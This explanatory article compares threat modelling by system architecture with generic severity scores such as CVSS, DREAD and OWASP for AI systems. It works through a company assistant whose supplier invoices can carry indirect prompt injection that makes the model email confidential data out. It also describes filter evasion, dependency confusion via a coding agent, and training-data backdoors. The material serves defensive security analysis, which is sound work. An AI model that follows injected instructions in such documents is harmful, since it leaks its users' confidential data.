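# Ranking AI security risks by system architecture or by generic severity

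## Threat models, severity scores and the terms they use

Security engineers usually find more problems in a computer system than they have time to fix, and they have two general procedures for ranking them. In architecture-based threat modelling, they draw the particular system, list what an attacker could do to each part, and rank the results by how easily an attacker can reach that part and how much harm would follow. In severity-based ranking, they look up or calculate a general score for each known flaw or class of attack, then work down from the highest. The most widely used score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. Both procedures are older than language models, and people now apply them to chatbots, AI agents and the software around them.

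A *threat* is something an attacker could do to a system, whether or not anyone knows of a flaw that would allow it. A *vulnerability* is a specific flaw that makes a threat possible. For example, every billing website faces the threat that a stranger might read a customer's invoices, and a site has a vulnerability if it shows visitors any invoice whose number they type into the address bar. A *component* is a part of the system that someone can attack or defend separately from the rest. *Exposure* is how easily an attacker can reach a component in a given deployment, and *impact* is the harm a successful attack on it would cause in that deployment.

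*Severity* is a property of the flaw, judged by its technical characteristics regardless of where the software runs. *Likelihood* is the chance that someone will exploit the flaw in a given place over a given period. *Risk* combines likelihood and impact, most simply by multiplying them.

Ranking two flaws by severity can give the opposite order from ranking them by risk. Suppose a company has a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.3 in the software that runs its cafeteria menu screens, and a flaw with a score of 5.1 in its payroll database. The first lets an attacker take full control of the screens, but they are on an isolated network and hold only the lunch menu. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year and the cleanup costs $1,000, the expected loss is $10 a year. The payroll flaw gives an attacker only limited access, but staff reach the database from the Internet, and a few altered bank details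 would be expensive. If the chance of an attack is 10% a year and the cost is $200,000, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. These figures are invented and real ones would be much less certain, but no plausible change to them would make the menu screens the greater risk.

### A small assistant, component by component

Suppose the same company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions from company documents and can send email. The *user* types a question into a *web application*, which staff can reach only from the company's network. The web application passes the question to an *orchestrator*, ordinary code that coordinates the other components. The orchestrator searches a *document store*, combines the passages it finds with the question and the company's standing instructions, and sends the combined text to a language *model* on an outside provider's servers. The model returns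 either an answer or a request to send an email. If it returns an email request, the orchestrator calls an *email tool*, which can write to any address. A mail rule automatically files suppliers' attachments in the document store.

A data-flow diagram shows these components, the outside parties and the data that moves between them. Double bars mark the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parties with different rights or trustworthiness.

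```
user --||--> web application ----> orchestrator <--||--> model
                                     ^      |
                                     |      +----> email tool --||--> any mailbox
suppliers' files --||--> document store
```

An employee has fewer rights than the server that answers their requests, so a boundary runs between the user and the web application. Another boundary separates the company from the model's provider. Confidential passages go out across it, and requests to send email come back. Information that crosses the email tool's boundary can leave the company permanently. The boundary at the bottom left lets any supplier put text it chooses into the store through an invoice, and it is easy to overlook because people rarely think of an invoice as outside input.

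With the drawing done, an engineer goes through it with a checklist. The usual one is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote at Microsoft in 1999 and whose name is made of the initials of six types of threat. Applied to the orchestrator, it yields something under every heading:

- *Spoofing*, or pretending to be someone else: another program on the network calls the orchestrator under a colleague's user name.
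- *Tampering*, or altering data or code: someone edits the file that holds the standing instructions.
- *Repudiation*, or denying an action: without logs, nobody can tie a sent email to the employee whose question led to it.
- *Information disclosure*: error messages contain passages from confidential files.
- *Denial of service*: one user's flood of long questions locks out everyone else.
- *Elevation of privilege*, or gaining rights one was never given: a junior employee's request runs with the orchestrator's own access to every document.

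Engineers usually check people and outside systems only for spoofing and repudiation, and data stores mainly for tampering, disclosure and denial of service. Even with these limits, a system with six components produces a list of a few dozen threats, which engineers then have to rank.

A simple way to get a severity score is to grade exposure and impact from 1 to 3 and multiply them. Exposure is 3 if anyone outside the company can reach the component, 2 if reaching it requires access to the company network, and 1 if it requires an administrator's or the provider's access. Impact is 3 if confidential documents leave the company or an attacker controls a server, 2 if an employee sees or does something they should not, and 1 if the result is delay or nuisance. Eight of the entries score as follows.

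| Threat | Component | STRIDE type | Exposure | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's file contains instructions that the model follows, and the assistant emails confidential passages out | Document store, then model and email tool | Tampering | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| An attacker runs code on the web server | Web application | Elevation of privilege | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Someone uses a colleague's stolen session | User | Spoofing | 2 | 2 | 4 |
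| A search returns passages that the employee has no right to read | Document store | Information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| An employee gets the assistant to send mail in a manager's name | Email tool | Spoofing | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| An intruder at the provider reads the prompts | Model | Information disclosure | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| No log links an email to the question behind it | Orchestrator | Repudiation | 2 | 1 | 2 |
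| Long prompts use up the provider's quota | Model | Denial of service | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying the grades is crude, because grades from 1 to 3 only record an order, and multiplication treats the step from 1 to 2 as if it had the same meaning on both scales. The table still shows how much the ranking depends on the design. The company can lower the first threat's score without changing the model. If it lets the email tool write only to in-house addresses, the threat's impact falls to 2 and its product to 6, level with the takeover of the web server. If it also stops filing suppliers' attachments automatically, exposure falls too.

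STRIDE is one of several checklists. Attack trees instead start from an attacker's goal and branch back through the steps that lead to it. MAESTRO provides a ready-made set of layers for AI agents.

### A conventional flaw under CVSS

Suppose the company's web application runs on a commercial server package, and a researcher finds a flaw in the package that lets anyone who can reach the server run code there by sending a crafted request, without logging in. The second row of the table now corresponds to a vulnerability, which CVSS can score.

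The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US-based non-profit. The current version, 4.0, dates from November 2023. In the official specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the score starts from eleven base metrics, each with two to four possible values. Five measure how hard a flaw is to exploit, and six measure the effects of exploiting it.

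| Base metric in v4.0 | What the analyst records | Value for the server flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Whether the attacker must get round built-in defences | Low |
| Attack Requirements | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | None |
| Privileges Required | What rights the attacker needs beforehand | None |
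| User Interaction | Whether another person must do something | None |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability of the vulnerable system | Loss of secrecy, of trustworthy data, of service | High, High, High |
| The same three for subsequent systems | Losses in other systems that the attack reaches | None, None, None |

The Attack Vector is "Network" even though this company's server can't be reached from the Internet. Base metrics describe the flaw wherever the package might run, and FIRST tells analysts to ignore a customer's own firewall rules when scoring them.

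Version 3.1, which many organisations and databases have used for years, turns such values into a number with a formula. It lacks Attack Requirements and has one set of impact metrics instead of two. Each value carries a fixed weight: "High" for confidentiality, integrity or availability counts 0.56, for instance, and a Network attack vector 0.85. The impact part for the server flaw begins with

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.915,

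which the formula multiplies by 6.42 to give 5.87. The exploitability part is the product of a constant and the weights for attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* defines the base score as the sum of the impact and exploitability parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal. The score here is 9.8. If the attacker needed an ordinary login, the exploitability part would drop to 2.84 and the score to 8.8.

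Version 3.1 also has a metric called Scope, which an analyst sets to "Changed" when the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. The calculation then uses a different impact formula and a multiplier of 1.08, which raises the server flaw's score to 10. Scope did not record which system suffered which losses. In version 4.0, FIRST removed it and had analysts rate the vulnerable system and any subsequent systems separately. A component that only the vulnerable system uses counts as part of that system. The specification gives the example of a database that serves only a smart speaker. The assistant's document store is therefore part of the assistant if nothing else uses it, while the company's mail server, on which everyone depends, is a subsequent system. An analyst who knows that the flaw also gives an attacker full control of the mail server would rate those three losses High as well,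 and the score would be 10. An analyst who only suspects this should not, because FIRST limits the rating to outcomes that the analyst is confident an attacker can achieve.

Version 4.0 also changed how the score is calculated. It has about 15 million possible combinations of metrics but only 101 possible scores. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the CVSS working group sorted the combinations into 270 sets of similar severity, had experts compare the sets with one another, and ranked them with the Elo algorithm, which chess federations use to rank players. Five members of the group then marked the boundaries between severity ratings, such as Low and Medium, and the group averaged their answers. A score is therefore looked up in a table of pooled expert opinion and corrected slightly for the details of each combination, which gives 9.3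 for the server flaw.

Both versions use the same severity bands: Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 and above). The server flaw scores 9.8 or 9.3, so it is Critical. The supplier's poisoned file is first in the architecture-based ranking but has no severity score, because it is only a threat so far and nobody has reported a specific flaw to rate.

### What a base score measures

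FIRST writes that the CVSS base score measures severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". The score reflects the intrinsic characteristics of the flaw, regardless of attacker activity or where the software runs. The *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* already carried the same warning as a heading. In the version 4.0 specification, FIRST also places some considerations outside the scope of CVSS, including legal requirements, the number of customers affected, monetary losses, threats to life or property, and damage to reputation.

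Two further groups of metrics let an organisation adjust the score for part of its own situation. In version 4.0, the only threat metric (a narrower use of the word "threat" than elsewhere) records how far exploitation has got: nobody has reported an exploit, someone has published a proof of concept, or attacks are under way. The environmental metrics let an analyst replace any base metric with its local value and state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter for the affected machine. Base metrics that the analyst does not replace keep their original values, but a blank for the state of exploitation or the importance of the machine counts as the worst case. Using a base score alone therefore means assuming that attackers are already exploiting the flaw and that the machine is vital. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*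 (2026) puts the share of catalogued vulnerabilities with known exploits at three to five percent, so the assumption about attackers is usually false.

Local context can therefore change a CVSS score, and comparisons of the two procedures have to allow for that. The implementation guide gives an example with exactly the same metrics as the server flaw above. Putting the machine behind a firewall lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.7, and making it accessible only from its own console lowers it to 8.6. With the firewall and an intrusion prevention system that recognises the attack, the score is 7.7. Reaching 6.4 takes five changes, the last of which is the information that the exploit exists only as a proof of concept. In the user guide's example of a database flaw with a base score of 5.1, taking the system off the Internet lowers the score by 0.2 points.

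On a network that outsiders cannot reach, the assistant's server flaw scores 8.7. It moves from Critical to High, which matters in a company that sets its deadlines by band, but it still ranks well above most other flaws. Correcting only for the isolated network also leaves the cafeteria screens at about 8.7, far above the payroll database at 5.1. The ranking begins to improve only when someone also records that the menu needs no protection. FIRST uses cafeteria signage as an example of a system where all three requirements are low, since employees can ask the staff what is for lunch if the menu is missing.

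FIRST claims only that the complete score is "much closer to" risk when an organisation fills in both groups thoroughly. That would be hard to do by hand, and the organisation has to supply the data itself. Software vendors publish only base scores because they cannot know how each customer has installed the product, and NVD does not supply the environmental part either.

The available evidence suggests that most users stop at the base score. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2023) surveyed 196 people who work with CVSS. In the published survey results, 108 of them (55%) said that their workplace mainly uses the base score without adaptation. Another 26 said that their workplace adapts it with the environmental metrics, 25 with both the environmental and the temporal metrics (the older name for the threat group), and 14 with the temporal metrics alone. About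 a quarter of the respondents therefore use the environmental metrics, which FIRST provides to account for local context. Nearly half (97) thought that users should do so. In addition, 110 said that their workplace uses CVSS to assess risk, although FIRST calls the base score insufficient for that purpose.

The respondents were volunteers, many of them in Germany, the United States and Britain, and they answered when CVSS 3.1 was current, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general or for today. Christopher Turner, an adviser to the NVD programme, also told README, for *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed*, that organisations "tend to only rely on the base metrics". FIRST still describes environmental enrichment by itself as rare in its 2026 guide, and recommends starting with threat data, which are free and easy to automate. SSVC, a decision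 tree that ends in an action instead of a number, is one answer to the same difficulty.

CVSS also rates flaws one at a time, whereas attackers often combine them. FIRST allows an analyst to score a chain of flaws by taking the ease of exploitation from the first and the impact from the last. If one flaw gives a remote attacker limited access and the next turns any local account into full control, the analyst can score the pair as a single remote attack that gains full control. But the analyst has to notice that the two flaws connect on a given machine. A data-flow diagram can show this if someone has drawn the connection, but a list sorted by score can't.

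### Why language models strain both procedures

*Prompt injection* is text that a model treats as an instruction although it came from someone with no right to instruct it. The standard defence against SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or a date, is to keep commands separate from data. Language models have no equivalent separation. The company's standing instructions, the employee's question and the supplier's invoice reach the model as one run of text, and what it does next depends on all of it. An attacker can inject a prompt without using the assistant, by putting an instruction in an invoice that a search later retrieves.

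An engineer can draw a trust boundary on the diagram between the supplier and the document store, but the orchestrator then pastes the supplier's words into the same prompt as the company's, and no component reliably enforces that boundary inside the prompt. The attack also fits several STRIDE categories. It is tampering when viewed at the store, spoofing if the invoice imitates the company's instructions, and elevation of privilege when viewed at the outgoing email. The category matters little as long as the threat is listed, but an engineer who checks each element in isolation could miss it, because the store, the model and the email tool may each be working as designed.

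The damage depends on which actions the model can trigger. An *agent* is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools. The assistant became a limited one when it got the email tool. Many agents connect to their tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a common interface. Each new MCP connection puts the tool's description into the prompt. It also adds a component and usually a trust boundary, so a diagram of the system can be out of date within hours.

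It is hard to decide what to score with CVSS, because the same model, equally susceptible to injected text, may be used in one product that can only give a wrong answer and in another that can empty a mailbox. For a similar problem with software libraries, FIRST advises analysts to score the library for the reasonable worst case and then score each product that contains it separately. A product that never calls the faulty function gets 0. This advice is sensible for models too, but it leaves most of the work to the second step. There the analyst needs to know the product's tools, data and permissions, which are roughly what a data-flow diagram records.

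Models commonly pick each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same injection may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. FIRST's specification defines low Attack Complexity on the assumption that an attacker "can expect repeatable success". Attack Requirements covers attacks that work only occasionally, such as those that depend on winning a race between two processes, and an analyst might stretch it to cover a model's randomness. But it has only two values, so an injection that works nine times in ten could receive the same score as one that works once in a hundred.

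Threat models can include a likelihood, but someone has to estimate it, and a handful of trials gives a poor estimate. If an injection works once in fifty attempts on average, a tester who tries it ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it succeed. An attacker who can send invoices all year can make many more attempts than the tester.

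## Mapping risks onto the parts of a generic AI system

An engineer diagramming an AI system for the first time may not know what can go wrong at each part. Several groups have therefore diagrammed a generic system, attached known risks to its parts, and published these maps for others to adapt. The maps divide the system into parts differently, which affects how easily an engineer can find a given threat.

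### Nine components and 78 risks

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a group of security and machine-learning specialists, published its first risk map in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT was released. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides the work of building and running a model into nine components and lists the risks at each. It also lists ten risks that arise only in the system as a whole.

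| Component | Risks listed | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | 13 | An attacker tampers with a data source |
| Dataset assembly | 8 | Someone who knows the filtering rules writes data that passes them |
| Datasets | 7 | An attacker poisons the training data |
| Learning algorithm | 11 | An insider alters the training settings |
| Evaluation | 7 | Test data too similar to the training data hide a fault |
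| Inputs | 5 | A tiny change to an image makes the model misread it |
| Model | 5 | A reused model contains hidden behaviour |
| Inference algorithm | 6 | Confidence scores help an attacker refine an input |
| Outputs | 7 | An attacker alters an answer on its way to the recipient |
| Whole system | 10 | Users trust the output too much to notice an attack |

The rows add up to 79, but McGraw and colleagues give the total as 78, presumably because two of the inference risks have the same number.

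Google's translation system illustrates how to use the map. The raw data include Wikipedia and news articles, dataset assembly turns the text into sentence pairs in two languages, and the public knows the inference algorithm as Google Translate. Once an engineer has matched the parts of a system to the map's components, they can go through the risks listed for each component.

After completing the component lists, McGraw and colleagues considered the system as a whole and picked the ten risks they judged most important, without scoring likelihood or impact. Adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) come first, followed by data poisoning and the manipulation of systems that keep learning while in use. Putting adversarial examples first is surprising, because in the same paper they complain that these get so much attention that they crowd out other risks, and they call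 data the most important thing to secure. Two of the ten, overfitting and results that nobody can reproduce, are engineering faults, not attacks. They included such faults deliberately, on the grounds that an unreliable system can't be secure. All nine components contribute to the top ten, but it includes no system-wide risks.

The number of risks listed for a component is a poor guide to its importance. The learning algorithm has the second-longest list, although McGraw and colleagues consider it far less of a security risk than the data. The length of each list depends partly on how finely they divided the subject. In a review on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack, a threat-modelling specialist, couldn't tell which issues belonged under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage", since insecure storage is itself a threat to confidentiality. He also pointed out that the component-by-component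 analysis offers no controls for the system as a whole. The second half of the paper partly fills that gap with ten general design principles, such as defence in depth.

### Seven layers and the paths between them

The nine components cover how someone makes a model and gets answers from it. An agent also has tools and permissions, and sometimes interacts with other agents. Huang (2025) proposed MAESTRO for such systems in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. He argued that STRIDE and similar methods give too little guidance on attacks against machine learning and on interactions between agents. The security firm Bishop Fox adds that an agent in a STRIDE diagram can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an outside actor all at once, so an engineer can't tell which threats to check it for.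 MAESTRO instead sorts threats into seven layers.

| Layer | What belongs there | One threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying model | Someone copies the model by querying it |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, vector stores, retrieval pipelines | An attacker puts malicious data into a retrieval pipeline |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | A library contains malicious code |
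| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, containers, cloud services | An attacker plants code in a container image |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs, monitoring | Logs expose confidential data |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers, including AI security agents | An attacker evades a security agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Applications, users, marketplaces for agents | Someone manipulates an agent into misusing its tools |

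In Huang's example of a threat that crosses layers, an attacker exploits a flaw in the container software, in layer 4, and gains access to a running agent. The attacker then writes malicious data into the agent's data store, in layer 2. The next time the developers update the model, they train it on that data, and the damage reaches layer 1, where repairing the container won't remove it.

The company assistant described earlier uses a model on an outside provider's servers. If the provider doesn't train on the company's documents, the last step can't happen. But the malicious data could still do harm in layer 2, because the orchestrator might retrieve it for the next question. The same break-in therefore has different consequences in two systems with the same layers.

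Huang lists five general kinds of cross-layer threat, including supply-chain attacks and lateral movement, in which an attacker uses access to one machine to reach others. He also recommends searching for such threats in a separate step, after analyzing each layer. This step is necessary, but a generic list can't help much with it. Seven layers allow 42 possible moves from one layer to another and 210 possible sequences through three different layers. Most of them don't exist in any particular system, and an engineer needs a diagram of the actual connections to know which do.

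The layers have already changed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open review in June, has ten layers in three domains. The alliance's accompanying architecture paper, *AI Agents* (2026), says that layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution, and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability. A team that sorted its threats by layer number in 2025 would have to sort them again.

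### Starting from assets instead of attacks

MITRE's ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI, describes the steps of each attack. To use it for threat modelling, an engineer takes an attack and looks for a flaw in the product that would permit each step. In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid call this top-down analysis and object that it scales badly. The engineer has to examine the whole product again for each new attack, and some steps may take place in a supplier's systems, which the engineer can't inspect.

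They start instead from assets, the things worth protecting, because the kinds of asset change much more slowly than the list of attacks. Suppose an engineer has to check 40 attacks against 12 parts of a system. Judging every pair separately takes 480 judgements. The engineer could instead record what an attacker could do at each part and what each attack requires, which takes 52 records, and have a program compare them. Each record takes more thought than a single judgement, but an additional attack adds one record instead of 12 judgements.

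Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues define eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, the criteria for testing or monitoring, the results of testing or monitoring, and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). For each asset, the engineer records which of nine capabilities an attacker could obtain. Four concern reading. An attacker may read the whole asset, read part of it, infer something about it from its effects, or see only when and how often someone uses it. Another four concern writing. An attacker may change the asset at will, make limited changes, influence it indirectly through another asset, or *contribute*, which means adding material without being able to read what is already there. The ninth is withholding the asset from its users.

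Conventional security analysis covers only confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it has no separate term for the ability to contribute data. Someone who can add a row to an ordinary database but can't read or alter the other rows usually has little power over the program that uses it. But if a language model reads the database, the added text can be a prompt injection. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues therefore call this capability "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI".

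Their method also describes each attack by the minimum an attacker must be able to do. One of their examples is a backdoor in an image classifier that blocks offensive advertisements. The attacker adds harmless advertisements with a hidden pattern to the training data, so the classifier learns to associate the pattern with acceptable content. Later the attacker puts the same pattern on an offensive advertisement, and the classifier lets it through. The attacker must be able both to contribute to the training dataset and to make limited changes to the inputs.

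The analysis engine compares the requirements with the recorded capabilities. If *R* is the set of requirements for an attack and *F* is the set of capabilities that attackers could obtain in the product, the rule is:

attack in scope ⇔ for every *r* in *R*, some *c* in *F* satisfies *r*

A stronger capability satisfies a weaker requirement, so an attacker who can rewrite a whole dataset can also contribute to it. The published algorithm returns the flaws or assumptions that supply each capability if an attack is in scope, or the requirement that no attacker can meet if it is out of scope. An engineer can reuse *F* when a new attack appears and *R* when analysing another product.

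Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues published the method while they were still building the knowledge base of attacks, and they report no test of how many real attacks the engine finds or wrongly excludes.

### Risks inside a rented model

Much of the 2020 Berryville list is of little use to a company that rents its model. Of the 69 risks at the nine components, 46 belong to the first five, from raw data to evaluation, and mostly concern work the provider finished before the company became a customer. Another 11 concern the model and the inference algorithm, which run on the provider's machines. The risks still relevant to the company are the 12 at inputs and outputs and some of those under raw data, which includes data the system uses in operation.

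In its 2024 analysis of large language models, BIML identified 81 risks and again named ten as the most important. It attributed 23 of the 81 to the "black box", meaning the parts of a foundation model that its supplier keeps closed to customers. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape Risks* (2024) explains that customers typically know little about how a provider collected and cleaned its training data, and that providers check the data only superficially because there is so much of it. According to Duo's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*, the opacity of the model's architecture is another of the risks.

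The top-ranked risk changed with the kind of system. Recursive pollution, in which a model's output ends up back in training data, is first on the 2024 list. In 2020, McGraw and colleagues mentioned such feedback loops under raw data, inputs and outputs, but left them out of the top ten.

BIML proposes regulation to address the black-box risks. In a talk abstract, McGraw describes the 23 risks as "screaming out for regulation", and the institute's press release, published in Journal of Cyber Policy as *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models*, proposes regulating foundation models first and their downstream uses afterwards. That may well be right, but an engineer who has to approve a product next month can't wait for regulation.

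In the meantime, that engineer can use the asset-centric method to record, for each component from outside, which capabilities an attacker might have obtained before it arrived and the reasons for ruling out others. Those reasons can rest on provenance records, the producer's reputation, or properties of the component, such as the amount of outside research on a popular model. These assumptions take the same form as those for the company's own assets, and the engine treats them like any other capability. Two products that use the same model can share the assumptions, because they concern how the supplier made the model, as long as someone checks that the reasons still hold.

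Reputation is weak evidence here. A large company is probably better at protecting its training servers than an anonymous account on a model-sharing site, but its reputation is much weaker evidence of whether someone planted text on the public web pages used to train its model. If an engineer wrongly rules out a capability, the engine will report the attacks that depend on it as out of scope, but the assumption is in writing, so a colleague can dispute it.

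### One poisoned invoice on each map

The assistant's highest-ranked threat was a supplier's invoice whose hidden instructions make the assistant email confidential passages to the supplier.

The 2020 Berryville map has no retrieval store and no tools. Its closest entries are under raw data, where McGraw and colleagues tell engineers to consider what happens when an attacker controls a data source. A careful reader would apply this to the suppliers. One of the system-wide risks, the confusion of data with commands, is close to the cause of the problem. But the attack doesn't fit the paper's categories well. McGraw and colleagues distinguish manipulating an input, which affects the model's response to that input, from manipulating training data, which affects its responses to later inputs. The invoice can affect responses to many later questions without any training. An engineer using the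 map would therefore find the untrustworthy source, but not the email that leaves the company.

MAESTRO covers the poisoned store in layer 2, under compromised retrieval pipelines, and the email in layer 7, under misuse of an agent's tools. An engineer who works through the layers would probably find both, though Huang's text doesn't connect them. Prompt injection links the two, but none of the seven lists mentions it. It comes up later, in a section on types of agent, where the example is an attacker who writes malicious prompts to get past a chatbot's safety filters. A team that gives each layer to a different person could record two moderate threats separately and miss the serious one.

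The asset-centric method makes the connection explicit. Applied to the assistant, it gives the supplier these capabilities:

| Asset | Supplier's capability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice | Change it at will | The supplier writes it |
| Document store | Contribute | The mail rule adds the invoice to files the supplier can't read |
| Model's input | Contribute | The orchestrator pastes the retrieved passage into the prompt |
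| Model's output, including requests to send email | Influence | The output depends on the input |
| Confidential passages | Read part | The email tool sends them to the supplier |

The supplier can add text but not read any at first, and ends up reading the company's files. To steal the passages this way, an attacker must be able to add text to the input and receive the outgoing email. If the company limits the email tool to in-house addresses, the supplier can no longer receive the email, and this version of the attack is out of scope. The supplier could still make the assistant tell an employee that a bank account number has changed, because this only requires adding text to the input.

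The engine would get this right only if the engineer kept a separate list of capabilities for each attacker. The published pseudocode puts them all in one set, although Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tell defenders elsewhere in the paper to distinguish between attackers with different access. After the change to the email tool, the set would still contain the supplier's ability to contribute to the input and an employee's ability to read the output, so the engine would report a theft that neither could commit alone. This false alarm errs on the side of caution, but it would lengthen the list of threats. Missing a real attack is more dangerous, and the engine would do so if the engineer forgot that retrieved passages become part of the model's input, because the third row would disappear.

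### From a map to a ranking

McGraw and colleagues write that each design deserves its own analysis, and they offer theirs as a starting point. BIML's 2024 analysis made the map more specific, but BIML still calls it a baseline and tells readers to examine the engineering of their own system. Huang likewise tells users to tailor the threats in each layer. Nobody in this debate claims that a generic map is enough, so the practical question is how much more analysis each system needs.

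The main example in *Threat Modeling for AI* is Enterprise RAG, a system that answers questions from company documents and has filters, called LLM Guards, before and after the model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues judged the document sources and the vector database well protected, but thought a sufficiently clever prompt might get past the filters, and recommended concentrating on that weakness. This useful advice depended on knowing which controls the system already had. The example also applies the paper's method loosely. The filters aren't one of the eight asset types, and much of the analysis uses plain "read", "write" and "execute" instead of the nine capabilities.

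Their second example, a coding agent, shows how an attack can run through parts that all work as intended. The attacker publishes a malicious package under the same name as one of a company's internal packages, then gets the agent to add that package to a project without specifying the company's private registry. The build tool downloads the public package, and the attacker's code runs inside the project. Under MAESTRO, this could be a supply-chain attack in layer 3 or tool misuse in layer 7. An engineer who files it under layer 3 might check the agent's own libraries and overlook the file that the agent is allowed to edit. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest forcing the build tool to use the private registry and requiring a person to approve changes to dependencies.

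Even a complete list of threats for the right system still has to be ranked. The asset-centric engine only identifies which attacks are possible, and a large product could have hundreds. MAESTRO includes a ranking step, in which the engineer uses a risk matrix to assess each threat's likelihood and impact, but Huang supplies no scales for either. The map's entry for a poisoned document is the same for every company, so each has to judge its own exposure and impact, as in the small table for the assistant.

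This extra work may explain why teams put it off. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, call the original framework an excellent conceptual map but observe that companies already have agents in production without threat models for them. They don't think the cause is a lack of knowledge. If they are right, a longer list of generic threats is unlikely to help much. There is also little evidence that the existing lists help. McGraw and colleagues, Huang, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report no trials comparing engineers who used their maps with engineers who worked without one.

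## Scoring 56 attacks on language models with four severity methods

A generic map lists threats and leaves each company to rank them. Another option is to score the known attacks once, in general terms, and have every company use the same ranking. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) scored 56 published attacks on language models with each of four established methods. They found little variation in the results and concluded that the methods are inadequate for such attacks. The IEEE Access version, Bahar and Wazan (2025), keeps that conclusion.

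The four methods are CVSS 3.1, SSVC (a decision tree), DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. The last two cover some things that a CVSS base score leaves out, such as the number of people affected and the financial damage.

### DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating

DREAD comes from Microsoft, and Michael Howard and David LeBlanc published it in a book in 2003. The name stands for five factors: damage potential, reproducibility (how easily an attacker can repeat the attack), exploitability (how little skill or equipment it takes), affected users and discoverability. *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a textbook chapter, gives each factor a scale from 0 to 10 with written reference points. For damage, 5 means that information has leaked and 10 that the whole system is destroyed. For exploitability, 10 means that the attacker needs only a web browser. The chapter adds the five values together,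 while Mansour Bahar and Wazan average them, which produces the same order:

DREAD score = (damage + reproducibility + exploitability + affected users + discoverability) / 5

Microsoft has since stopped using DREAD internally, although some companies and government bodies still use it. DREAD can score attacks in the abstract, but in Microsoft's *Threat Model Analysis*, a team first lists the threats to its own environment and then uses the five factors to rank them.

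The OWASP Risk Rating comes from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security. An engineer rates 16 factors from 0 to 9. Four describe the attackers (skill, motive, opportunity and number) and four describe the flaw (how easy it is to find, how easy it is to exploit, how well attackers know about it, and how likely an attack is to go unnoticed). The average of these eight is the likelihood. Four more cover technical impact, and the last four cover business impact (financial damage, reputation, legal compliance and privacy). Averages below 3 are Low, those from 3 to just under 6 are Medium, and the rest are High. A matrix combines likelihood and impact into a severity. For example, a High likelihood and a Medium impact give High, and two Highs give Critical.

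OWASP tells engineers to use a flaw's business impact instead of its technical impact if they have good information about the business impact. In its example, a flaw has a likelihood of 4.4, a technical impact of 7.25 and a business impact of 2.25. Its severity is High based on the technical impact but Low based on the business impact, which depends on what the system is for.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan changed the method. They used a scale from 1 to 10, left out one technical factor (whether anyone can trace the attacker), averaged the technical and business impacts, and multiplied the result by the likelihood. Their published scores also include a division by 10 that their formula omits:

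OWASP score = likelihood × impact / 10

Mansour Bahar and Wazan also redefined two OWASP factors in ways that reverse their meaning. OWASP's skill factor measures how skilled the attackers are, because a more capable group is more dangerous. The redefined factor measures how much expertise the attack requires, but a high value still raises the score, so a harder attack appears more likely. They also replaced attackers' knowledge of the flaw with defenders' knowledge of it, so better-informed defenders raise the score too.

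One of the 56 attacks is indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack that the poisoned invoice carries out. Its scores are as follows.

| Method | Values | Calculation | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Damage 8, reproducibility 8, exploitability 8, affected users 7, discoverability 6 | 37 / 5 = 7.4 | High |
| OWASP Risk Rating | Attackers 6.75, flaw 6.25, technical impact 5.33, business impact 6.25 | 6.5 × 5.79 / 10 = 3.8 | High |
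| CVSS 3.1 | Network, high complexity, no privileges, user interaction; confidentiality Low, integrity High, availability None | 4.22 + 1.62, rounded up to 5.9 | Medium |

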